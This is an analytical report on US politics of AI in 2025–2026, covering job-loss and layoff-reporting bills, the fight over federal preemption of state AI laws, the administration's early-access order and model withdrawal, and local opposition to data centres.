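Much of the American left was not ready to follow Sanders. In *The left is missing out on AI*, Kagan-Kans (2026) argued that left-wing writers and magazines had mostly dismissed language models as autocomplete programs that understand nothing, and that Sanders stood apart from them. People who think a technology barely works will find it hard to warn that it is about to take everyone's job, and Leicht's forecast did not allow for this obstacle.

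More Democrats had proposals on job loss by the second half of 2026. In August, Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act. The bill would tax large AI companies on their revenue from AI products or the value of the tokens they sell, whichever was higher (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). Tokens are the short pieces of text by which companies measure and price the use of their models. The money would fund a Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care through grants to states, cities, unions and others.

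Casar's tax rate would rise with unemployment, so the programme would grow when more people needed work. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, and AI companies would then pay more for job losses they had not caused. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company using the model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to cut its workforce costs. Tax officials would therefore have to work out why the company had adopted AI.

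Ron Wyden of Oregon chose to work through unemployment insurance, which avoided the problem of proving what caused a job loss. His Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced on October 23, 2026, would set federal minimum standards for a system that the states mostly run, and would cover more kinds of workers. Benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5%, compared with the usual maximum of 26 (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). That threshold is about twice the rate in June 2026, so the extension would not help a paralegal who lost a job to AI in an otherwise healthy economy.

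Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, co-sponsored Wyden's bill, along with Elizabeth Warren and Michael Bennet, so by then the subject had moved well beyond Sanders and the party's left. But the election was only eleven days away. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) described the bill as one of a series in Congress, many of which would set up training programmes.

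### Bills to count AI layoffs

Some Republicans were worried about jobs too. In November 2025 Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to make employers report how AI was affecting their workforces. Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) described the bill as a sign of concern in both parties, while the administration was promoting AI. Hawley went further than most Democrats, saying AI was "already replacing American workers" and repeating the prediction of 10–20% unemployment, according to Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025).

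The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would state how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacant positions they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the figures within 60 days of the quarter's end, and would have 180 days from the bill's enactment to decide which privately held companies must also report.

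The bill would require employers to count layoffs "substantially due" to AI replacing the person's work. It doesn't define that phrase or set a penalty for a false report, so companies could still choose the explanation that suited them, as they do now when they announce layoffs. The rule on unfilled positions is more promising, because the evidence so far points more to slower hiring of young people than to layoffs. But it covers only positions that someone held in the previous quarter, so a law firm that cut its next intake of graduates from 20 to five might have nothing to report.

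AIP's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a legislative tracker page, listed two Democratic co-sponsors and no Republican ones for Hawley's bill. PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* listed the bill as still in committee. Steven Horsford, a Nevada Democrat, drafted matching reporting rules in the House in April 2026 (Office of Rep. Horsford, 2026).

A milder bill won more Republican support. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025, joined by Republicans Jon Husted and Roger Marshall and Democrats John Hickenlooper and Maggie Hassan. According to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026), the bill would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and encourage companies to share data. It would also make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in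 a mass layoff.

At a Senate hearing on the Banks bill in July 2026, experts mostly played down the risk of mass unemployment and expected a change in the tasks people do at work. Senators could support the bill whether or not they agreed with the experts. Much of the appeal of a data bill is that its supporters don't have to take a position on what AI will do or who should pay for its effects. Warner and Hickenlooper defended their separate bills in nearly the same words, saying that good policy starts with good data.

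One outspoken senator does not refute Leicht, who said only that Republicans were less likely than Democrats to turn against AI. Hawley's failure to attract other Republicans supports Leicht's claim. But Leicht underestimated how easily a senator could break with the administration on this subject. Democratic strategists interviewed for *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) worried that Hawley and others like him would claim the issue before Democrats did.

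### What unions asked for

The AFL-CIO, a federation of unions that represent nearly 15 million people, published an AI agenda in October 2025, according to Axios' *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush* (2025). The first principle in the AFL-CIO's *AI in the Workplace* is to strengthen labour rights and collective bargaining. Other principles, listed in The School Leader's *AFL-CIO Launches “Workers First Initiative on AI”*, include preventing harmful uses of AI at work and protecting copyright. The federation said it wanted to encourage innovation as well as protect workers, and it did not ask for a halt to AI.

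Bargaining can protect jobs without any new law, and Sanders's staff gave examples of what unions had already won. Port workers on both coasts had contracts with protections against losing their jobs to automation. Video game testers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, had an agreement that committed the company to using AI to add to their abilities without harming them. Actors had won limits on training AI with their work in commercials.

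These agreements bind only the employers who sign them, and only about one in ten US workers belongs to a union. Few union members have private-sector office jobs, where exposure to AI is highest. The AFL-CIO therefore emphasises making it easier for workers to organise, which was also its main demand before AI.

### How the administration replied

Leicht expected Republicans to accept that some office jobs would disappear and to talk about the manual jobs that would replace them. Instead, administration officials mostly denied that large losses were coming. Days after Amodei's warning in 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said he did not expect "a giant wave of unemployment". Struyk, reporting for CNN, quotes him as saying that it is very hard to replace a whole job and easier to replace pieces of one.

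NTD's *I Remain Very Skeptical AI Is Going to Destroy Everyone’s Job* describes posts in which Vice President J.D. Vance called fear of AI a distraction from the larger threats of trade and immigration, both targets of Trump's 2016 campaign. Vance complained that in the 1990s and 2000s people had blamed automation for jobs lost to globalisation.

Other officials trusted the market or pointed to the statistics. A White House adviser said in September 2025 that people calling for government intervention underestimated how well companies would adapt, according to Axios' *White House adviser says AI job fears "underestimate" workers* (2025). TechRadar's *There's no sign in the data* reported in May 2026 that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, saw "no sign in the data" that AI was putting anybody out of work. National employment figures gave Hassett some support, but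 he overstated the case, since there was already evidence of damage to young people's prospects in occupations exposed to AI.

The administration did accept that it needed better information. In Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (August 2026), Keith Sonderling of the Labor Department said that data from technology companies would supplement government surveys and that the findings would be public. This would give the government some of what Hawley and Warner wanted without their reporting mandate. Sonderling still expected AI mainly to help people do their jobs and to create new ones.

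Trump also considered an idea closer to the populists' demands. News Times' *AI job loss scare looms over American politics* (2026) reported in June that he was preparing to meet the heads of AI companies to discuss the government taking shares in their companies. Public ownership could give taxpayers part of the profits if AI replaced workers. Sanders's staff had proposed something similar, but with workers holding the shares.

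Some of the optimism about construction work came from outside the White House. *AI and the Labor Market*, a paper from the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, credits AI investment with pay rises of 25–30% for many construction workers. It cites an estimate that the AI boom created more than 110,000 construction jobs in 2024, and notes that Loudoun County, which has more data centres than any other US county, had the fastest employment growth in Virginia.

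Those gains are small next to the possible losses. There is about one such job for every 55 of the six million workers whom the Brookings researchers considered both highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, though investment has grown a lot since 2024. Fortune (2025) pointed out that data centres also need far fewer people once they are running. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Leicht later doubted that the trades could absorb many displaced workers, because companies will eventually have built most of the infrastructure. He had originally argued that the story could work politically even if the numbers were small, but that depended on people liking the data centres, and local opposition to them soon became a political problem of its own.

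Leicht's claim about which places AI would affect had stronger support. Another Brookings analysis found that 62 of the 100 counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024 (Bove, 2026, *AI is primarily a blue state problem*), even though Democrats carried fewer than one in five of all US counties that year. But exposure was also high in Arizona and Georgia, which Trump won, and nearly half of Republicans told pollsters they were worried about AI and jobs, so Republican politicians could not safely treat the problem as confined to Democratic cities.

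### What the campaigns talked about

Democratic leaders were slow to make AI a national campaign theme. In December 2025, The Nation cited an argument that opposition to AI was "electorally compelling", but nine months later all five strategists Winsor interviewed still wanted the party to be more aggressive on the issue. They blamed donors' money, timid leaders and the party's economic instincts. Leicht told ChinaTalk that AI might get fairly little attention in the midterms because many politicians in both parties were "still hiding", unsure what voters wanted and what to propose.

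Individual candidates moved faster. Just before the vote, the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that wants tougher rules for large technology companies, published *The AI Election* (2026), a review of campaign advertising. It found messages about AI or "tech accountability" in 136 races: 100 for the House, 17 for the Senate and 19 for governor. Democratic campaigns used them in 125 races and Republican campaigns in 28. The group put the combined spending at about $60 million "by some estimates", or roughly $440,000 a race. It said Democrats and their allies had run just two ads mentioning Big Tech from 2020 to 2024.

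The group has an interest in a high number because it used the results to urge Democrats to keep attacking the industry. It also counted races rather than airtime, so a single ad was enough to include a race. Its 2026 search went back only to July 1, so the figure of two earlier ads comes from outside that search, which makes the comparison between the two periods rough. The count could also be too low, because the group's monitoring service missed some stations and all streaming television. These problems cannot account for an increase this large.

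But very little of this advertising seems to have been about jobs. The most common themes were the cost of living, which the ads often blamed on data centres, and corruption in Washington. Mary Peltola, the Democratic candidate for Senate in Alaska, blamed Big Tech's data centres for rising bills. James Talarico in Texas attacked his opponent's donations from the technology industry. The researchers also noticed ads about pausing data centres, the dangers of AI, children's safety and the use of AI to deny health coverage, but listed none about job loss.

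The choice of search terms may explain some of this. The researchers looked for phrases such as "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "online safety", but their published terms did not include "jobs", "layoffs" or even "artificial intelligence". The search could have missed an ad warning that AI would take people's jobs if the ad used none of their phrases, so their count cannot show what share of AI advertising was about work.

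Fundraising emails are a better test, because campaigns send so many and keep the wording that brings in money. Free Systems' *AI is the Democratic Party's Next Villain* examines about 280,000 emails that candidates have sent since 2017. Only about 0.7% of Democratic emails in 2026 were substantially about AI, but that was triple the share a year earlier. Of the 73 AI emails from 2026, 26% were mainly about money, oligarchy and corruption. Data centres and energy costs came second, the Trump administration's use of AI third, and jobs fourth, at 12%.

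That is about nine emails on AI and jobs, fewer than one in a thousand that Democrats sent, while around 15% of Democratic emails since early 2025 had mentioned billionaires. Seventy-three emails is a small sample, and appeals to donors may differ from what candidates tell undecided voters. But donors are mostly committed supporters, the group Leicht expected to find a populist message about jobs most appealing.

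Near the end of the campaign, a Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, launched $4 million of ads on AI against House Republicans in Wisconsin, Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. Curi (2026), in *Dems to test AI backlash in key House races*, reported on October 29 that the ads would attack the Republicans for voting in 2025 to block state AI regulation as part of a budget bill. The group's own polls found that voters in the four districts cared more about this than about disputes over data centres, and trusted Democrats more than Republicans, by seven to ten points, to hold AI executives accountable.

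The ad campaign was a weak test of AI as an election issue, though people called it one. The ads started less than a week before election day, the group left no matched districts without ads for comparison, and Democrats gained so widely that November that nobody could learn much from four results. The choice of message is more informative. The group had $4 million to spend on ads that drew on public anxiety about AI, and it chose to attack a vote on who may regulate the technology.

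"Jobs-driven" therefore fits much of what members of Congress proposed, but not how most candidates campaigned. Fear for jobs may still have helped the campaigns indirectly. Free Systems cites polling by the Democratic analyst David Shor suggesting that voters see AI and the cost of living as parts of one rigged system. Someone worried about work may therefore respond to an ad about electricity bills. It is also easier to blame a company for a bill that has already arrived than for a layoff that may never happen.

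## The attempt to override state AI laws and the division among Republicans

### The ten-year ban in the 2025 budget bill

In May 2025, the House passed Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation that House Republicans had added. This was the vote that Tomorrow Together's ads attacked. The ban went further than ordinary preemption because it would have set aside state rules without creating federal ones.

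A budget bill appealed to Republicans because the Senate can pass one by a simple majority, without Democratic votes. But the Senate's Byrd Rule keeps out measures that are mainly about something other than the budget, and a plain ban on state AI laws would probably have broken it. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore made the ban a condition of federal funding. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, states would have had to observe a "temporary pause" to qualify for additional funds from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, accepted this version.

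A state could now keep its AI laws if it gave up the money. That choice would probably have been hardest for rural states, many of which have Republican governments.

Legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors opposed the plan. Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, once Trump's press secretary, led the governors, who included those of Georgia, Utah and Alaska. Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025) noted that many of these states had passed their own AI laws. In their letter to congressional leaders, the Republican governors (2025) praised the rest of the bill but wrote that this one small part threatened "to undo all the work states have done" to protect people from the misuse of AI.

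Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that the ban would weaken state laws on children's online safety and privacy. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to cut it to five years and exempt some laws, including ones that protected children or limited deepfakes. Critics thought the changes made the ban worse. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) criticized a new clause against any state law that "disproportionately burdens" AI systems. A law written specifically about AI will nearly always burden AI more than anything else, so a company could have used the clause to challenge many of the laws that the exemptions were meant to save.

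The deal collapsed within about a day. Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, in sponsoring an amendment to remove the ban. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 early on July 1.

That total exaggerates Republican senators' opposition to preemption. Republicans held 53 seats, so three defections would have produced a 50–50 tie, which the ban could survive, but four would have defeated it. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a blog post on the night's events, quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican votes against the ban after Blackburn changed her mind. Cruz still hoped to win then. Once it was clear he would lose, his allies had nothing to gain by publicly supporting an unpopular measure, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against removal, and according to the same post he was opposing every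 amendment on principle. Brett Guthrie, who chaired the House committee responsible for the subject, promised to keep working for preemption.

### The arguments over preemption

Companies usually train an AI model once and sell access to it everywhere, so a strict law in one large state can change the product for the whole country. Two House Republicans, Evans and Langworthy, complained that New York's law on advanced models made the state a "de facto national regulator", as S&P Global reported. People in Texas and Ohio did not elect the legislators who passed that law, so supporters of preemption could reasonably argue that Congress should make decisions with national effects.

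They also argued that conflicting rules hurt small companies most. States enacted 145 AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024, and start-ups, unlike large companies, often can't afford the lawyers needed to follow them all. Gage describes a belief on the Tech Right that regulation therefore entrenches the biggest companies. Some of those companies evidently disagreed, since the ban was the top priority of firms including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

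The argument about small companies is stronger against some state laws than others. A Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination" placed duties on businesses that used AI as well as those that built it, so it could have applied to fairly small ones. Laws on frontier AI generally apply only to developers of very large models, which few start-ups can afford to train. State legislators also copy one another's rules, which reduces conflicts between states, although they tend to add new requirements when they do.

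Supporters' other main argument was that state rules would slow American companies in a race with China for the most capable AI. But a strict federal law could slow them just as much, so this is an argument for light regulation at both the state and federal levels. The 2025 ban would have kept regulation light because it came with no federal standard.

The lack of a standard was also the best argument against the ban. In *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (Gross, 2025), Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, said that Congress should not stop states from dealing with AI if it was not prepared to do so itself. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah who had spent five years at Google, called a decade "a lifetime in technology", according to Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast federal AI regulation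 moratorium*. *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* argues that the ban's supporters were urging everyone else to wait and see before regulating, yet the ban would have stopped states from enforcing existing laws. It adds that Congress could have waited until a particular state law caused trouble and then overridden that one.

Conservatives also objected that the federal government had no business taking this power from the states. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium* reprints the governors' complaint that Congress was about to take away, without proper public debate, every state's right "to regulate this technology in any way". Conservatives could share this objection without agreeing on what AI laws should contain.

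Fear for jobs played some part in the opposition. The governors mentioned that AI would alter jobs, and Republicans who broke with their party argued that the ban would endanger jobs, let deepfakes spread and infringe states' rights, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025). But the state laws that opponents wanted to save had little to do with layoffs. After the vote, Cantwell cited laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving vehicles, while Blackburn was concerned about children and privacy.

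### The two Republican camps

Most of the people who ran the administration's technology policy supported the ban, including White House advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Cruz and much of Silicon Valley also backed it. The industry's super PAC network, Leading the Future, later campaigned for the same goal of a single federal law.

The opponents included populists such as Steve Bannon and Josh Hawley, Republican governors and state legislators, and conservative family-policy groups. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* also lists the House Freedom Caucus, a group of hard-right members, and the advocacy arm of the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank. On Bannon's show, the conservative activist Mike Davis urged viewers to call their senators to stop an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar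 Big Tech monopolists". According to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, Davis also texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, and said that Sacks, Lutnick and Cruz were pressing the president hard to back the ban.

Trump stayed neutral on the ban, at least in public. He never said anything specific about it, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Republican senators could therefore vote against it without defying him, so the vote was a poor test of whether populists could beat the Tech Right when Trump took a side.

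The opponents wanted different things. Bannon and Davis were fighting the technology companies, the family groups wanted to protect children, and the governors wanted to keep their own power to legislate. They could work together because they only had to block the override. Passing a law would have meant agreeing on its contents, and a few months later Hawley struggled to find Republican co-sponsors for a bill to make employers report AI layoffs.

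### The defence bill and the December 2025 order

Supporters of preemption next tried to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes this defence bill every year, so a measure inside it can become law without enough support to pass by itself. On November 26, 2025, Representative Doris Matsui, a California Democrat, and her colleagues wrote to the leaders of both parties in both chambers to oppose any such attempt (Matsui (2025)). The attempt to use the defence bill also failed.

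By then the White House was planning an executive order that would penalise states for "onerous" AI laws. A draft had leaked on November 19, as reported in Broadband Breakfast's *Draft Executive Order Would Tie Non-Deployment Funding to State AI Regulation* (2025). Trump signed the final order on December 11, with Sacks, Cruz and Lutnick beside him. He had now sided with the Tech Right, and an executive order did not need the votes of 50 senators.

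A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave them several ways to do it:

- The Justice Department would set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they interfered with commerce between states.
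- The Commerce Department would publish a list of onerous state laws within 90 days, by March 11, 2026. States on the list would lose access to BEAD's "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after paying for new connections. Other agencies would consider attaching similar conditions to their own grants.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would explain when its ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make companies alter a model's "truthful outputs". The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models.
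- White House advisers would draft a bill for Congress to override state laws that conflicted with the administration's policy.

Trump promised that the bill would leave some state laws alone, including those on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and how state governments buy and use AI. But these exceptions applied only to the bill, and nothing in the order stopped the Justice Department from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list. States had to rely on the White House's assurance that it would not target laws that protected children and consumers or prevented fraud.

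Sanders and Schneier wrote in March 2026 that the order had "neutered" states' ability to regulate AI. They were right that it served the industry at the expense of Trump's populist supporters, but they overestimated its power.

### What happened to the lawsuits and the money

The Commerce Department missed its deadline and had still not released its list when the law firm Jenner & Block published *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, sometime after April 24. The delay held up other parts of the plan, because the order used the list to decide which states would lose broadband money, and the Federal Communications Commission's time to act began only after the list was published.

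The broadband money remained on hold. In March, NTIA postponed its guidance on how states could spend $21 billion of BEAD funds and which states might be ineligible (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). Its head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee in June that guidance would come "this summer" (Roll Call, *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). In September, the agency set aside some of the money for homes and businesses that still had no service, but said more guidance was not coming right away (Neenan, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*, 2026). States were still waiting at the end of that month (Keith, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*, 2026). Because the delay affected states with and without AI laws, it gave them little reason to repeal those laws.

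The Justice Department was more active, though it joined cases that others had filed. On April 9 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to stop Colorado's discrimination law before it took effect on June 30. Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the suit. It argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional differences in outcome between groups, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. The law firm Jenner & Block noted that the department's complaint mentioned no effects on other states. The case therefore did not test the main argument for preemption, that a patchwork of state laws harms the national market.

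Colorado's legislature then repealed the provision against algorithmic discrimination. The lawsuit may have contributed, although Colorado had already postponed the law once, before Trump signed his order. In July the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal law "impliedly preempted" measures like Colorado's where they conflicted with it. Stateline pointed out that Colorado had already repealed the provision the FTC objected to.

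In August the Justice Department supported xAI again, this time against Minnesota's ban on "nudify" tools, which make fake nude pictures of real people (Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). This was hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance about laws that protect children and consumers. It also put the administration at odds with the conservatives who had fought the 2025 ban on state AI laws because of deepfakes.

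States kept legislating on AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report from June, quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, as saying that legislators had introduced more AI bills than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. Illinois legislators passed a frontier AI bill almost unanimously. The bill borrowed California and New York's requirement that large developers have plans to prevent catastrophes, and added an independent audit of whether developers follow them. Its Democratic sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, saying Illinois was "pretty independent". The same report found no sign that the White House had gone to court or withheld money under the order. It was right about the money, but the Colorado case undercuts its finding about the courts.

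The order may still have deterred state legislators from introducing some bills. Legislators had become more cautious, moving from broad laws against biased AI to narrower ones on subjects such as chatbots and children. But governors of both parties had rejected or weakened the broad bills for their own reasons, as Newsom did with SB 1047, so it is hard to attribute the change to Trump.

### Proposals for a national standard

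In March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress to override state AI rules that conflicted with the administration's approach, and to protect children, intellectual property and free speech. The framework improved on the 2025 ban in one respect, because states would get some federal rules in exchange.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more specific trade in a draft bill on June 4. Large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, the bill would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

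The draft addressed several objections to the 2025 ban. Its ban was much shorter, it came with a federal rule, and because it covered only development, states could probably have kept regulating how people use AI, including children's chatbots. But the focus on development made it worse for AI safety advocates, because the laws they had fought for in California, New York and Illinois regulated the development of advanced models. A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). If AI capabilities kept doubling every four months, the pace McGuire cited, they would double nine times in the three years before states could regulate development again.

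Leading members of both parties attacked the draft within days. Most critics of preemption did not object to federal regulation itself. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general asked Congress to immediately create a comprehensive framework for AI development, according to *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The two sides disagree about whether federal law should set a minimum standard that states may exceed or a maximum that they may not. Companies would gain much less from a minimum, because they would still have to follow the strictest state's rules.

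### Early access to models and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the Trump administration itself began to control the release of frontier models, even though the fight over state laws makes it look opposed to nearly all AI regulation.

The change started with concern about models that could find and exploit flaws in software. Trump planned to sign an order on May 21 but put it off, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He had reportedly taken calls from technology executives and from Sacks, the former White House AI adviser (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other outsiders got it, and some in the industry wanted 14. The order Trump signed on June 2 allowed 30 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).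 The Tech Right did not stop the order, but it evidently still had enough influence to weaken it.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government select together. Because these partners get the model before the public does, the government could have it considerably more than a month before ordinary customers, although some summaries describe the period as 30 days before public release.

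Trump specified in the order that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. According to King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*, the White House also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, saying that such "government overreach" would chill free speech and innovation.

Ten days later, on June 12, the administration forced Anthropic to take its two most powerful models off the market. The Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, rather than the new order. The Brennan Center (2026) called this a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. A company that sells access online can't easily tell which customers are foreign citizens, which is presumably why Americans lost access too. Anthropic resumed selling both models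 on July 1.

The administration may have been punishing Anthropic, which it had been fighting since the company asked for limits on how the military could use Claude. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that this dispute mattered more than any alarm about the model. But on June 26 OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the administration, confirmed that it would at first offer its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the government pressured OpenAI to do this, and that OpenAI did not think the arrangement should become "the long-term default". Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took the restriction as a sign that the policy applied to the whole industry. Resentment may still have affected how the administration treated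 Anthropic, which lost products it was already selling, while OpenAI only had to delay a wider launch.

Think tanks with opposing politics concluded that the United States now had a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the framework "de facto involuntary". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, called it voluntary "in name only" and noted that officials had reportedly finished it in early August without making it public.

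"Licensing" is a fair description of the effect, since a company could not freely sell its best model until officials were satisfied. But a licensing law would normally set out what a company must prove, how long officials may take and how to appeal, and here a company had to guess all three. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned in May that any administration with this power could use it to extract concessions from AI companies, including on speech. Anthropic itself thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

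Republicans were divided over AI regulation. Republican governors defended their states' right to regulate, and populists wanted to restrain the companies. The administration fought state rules but was willing to restrict individual models when its own officials made the decision. Sacks and his allies had persuaded Trump to oppose state AI laws, but this did not protect the industry from federal restrictions.

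In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force against state AI laws. In November 2026, the department announced another task force to coordinate its own criminal and civil cases involving AI and to work with the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

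## Local opposition to data centres

While Washington and the states fought over who could regulate AI models, towns and counties already controlled permission to build the data centres where companies train and run them. These are buildings full of computers, with the equipment to power and cool them. Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft expected to spend more than $700 billion on US data centres in 2026, according to ABC News' *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm* (2026), an Associated Press report from August. Local authorities issue most of the permits, so White House support could do little for a company when a council refused one.

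### What residents object to

Common complaints about data centres include higher utility bills, water use, noise, lower property values and the loss of green space, according to *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, the first report from Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to them. Residents experience nearly all of these problems directly, which makes a data centre much easier to campaign against than a language model.

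The main complaint varies from place to place. In Springdale, Pennsylvania, the edge of a planned 47-acre site was about 100 feet from a row of houses, according to News From The States' *‘We don’t want it’* (2026). In New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI were building Project Jupiter, a $165 billion complex, during a drought. An environmental group challenged the state's approval of wells to supply it, and farmers and ranchers worried about their water rights.

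The promise of jobs often fails to win local support for data centres. In Lordstown, Ohio, a developer wanted to build a $3.6 billion campus on 133 acres of industrial land. It expected to employ 1,600 workers at the peak of construction but only 120 afterwards, at an average of more than $84 an hour, according to *AI is powering Trump’s economy, but American voters are getting worried* (Niquette and Cook, 2025). That is $30 million of investment for each permanent job. The region had lost 40% of its manufacturing jobs in two decades, and the village council wanted to keep the land for something that would employ more people. Its president, Robert Bond, said, "We don’t see the advantage tying up large industrial acreage for 120 jobs."

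Tax breaks add to the resentment. Ohio exempts data centres from state sales tax, and in 2025 Governor Mike DeWine, a Republican, stepped in to keep the exemption. States with such exemptions lose tax revenue on the computers, which are a large part of a data centre's cost and need regular replacement. By August 2026, governors in some states had halted these exemptions for new projects.

The industry's defenders say data centres bring investment, construction work and tax revenue. DeWine argued that they also attract other businesses. Many analysts credited the AI boom with more than half of US economic growth in the first half of 2025. The Lordstown developer offered $10.8 million for water infrastructure and contributions to a community fund, and its lawyers said the project would pay millions of dollars in property taxes. An energy specialist at the Ohio Manufacturers' Association said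 in the association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) that Ohio should not "slam the door on major technology investment", but conceded that people's frustration had causes.

Property tax revenue is probably the best argument for accepting a data centre, because the money can stay in the place that puts up with the noise. But this only holds if the council hasn't given the tax away to attract the project. Construction work soon ends, and most of the gains from economic growth go to people who live elsewhere.

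### How a data centre can raise household bills

Electricity prices affect far more people than noise does. A utility has to recover its fixed costs, such as power lines and power stations, from its customers. A large new customer such as a data centre adds to these costs, but it also buys a lot of electricity, which lets the utility spread them over more sales. Household bills can therefore rise or fall, depending on which effect is larger.

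Suppose, using invented figures, that a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and has fixed costs of $500 million. Each kilowatt-hour then carries 5 cents of fixed cost. A 500-megawatt data centre running at about 90% of its capacity would buy another 4 billion kilowatt-hours. If the utility had to spend an extra $340 million a year on lines and power stations to serve it, and spread all its fixed costs evenly, the new figure would be:

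($500 million + $340 million) ÷ 14 billion kilowatt-hours = 6 cents

A household that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $100 more. Changing the assumptions changes the result a great deal:

- If the new equipment cost only $200 million a year, fixed costs would stay at exactly 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. If it cost less than that, households would save money.
- If regulators made the data centre pay the full $340 million, households would pay no more than before.
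- If the company closed the data centre after the utility had built everything, the remaining customers would have to cover $840 million between them. Fixed costs would rise to 8.4 cents, and the household would pay $340 a year more than it did at the start.

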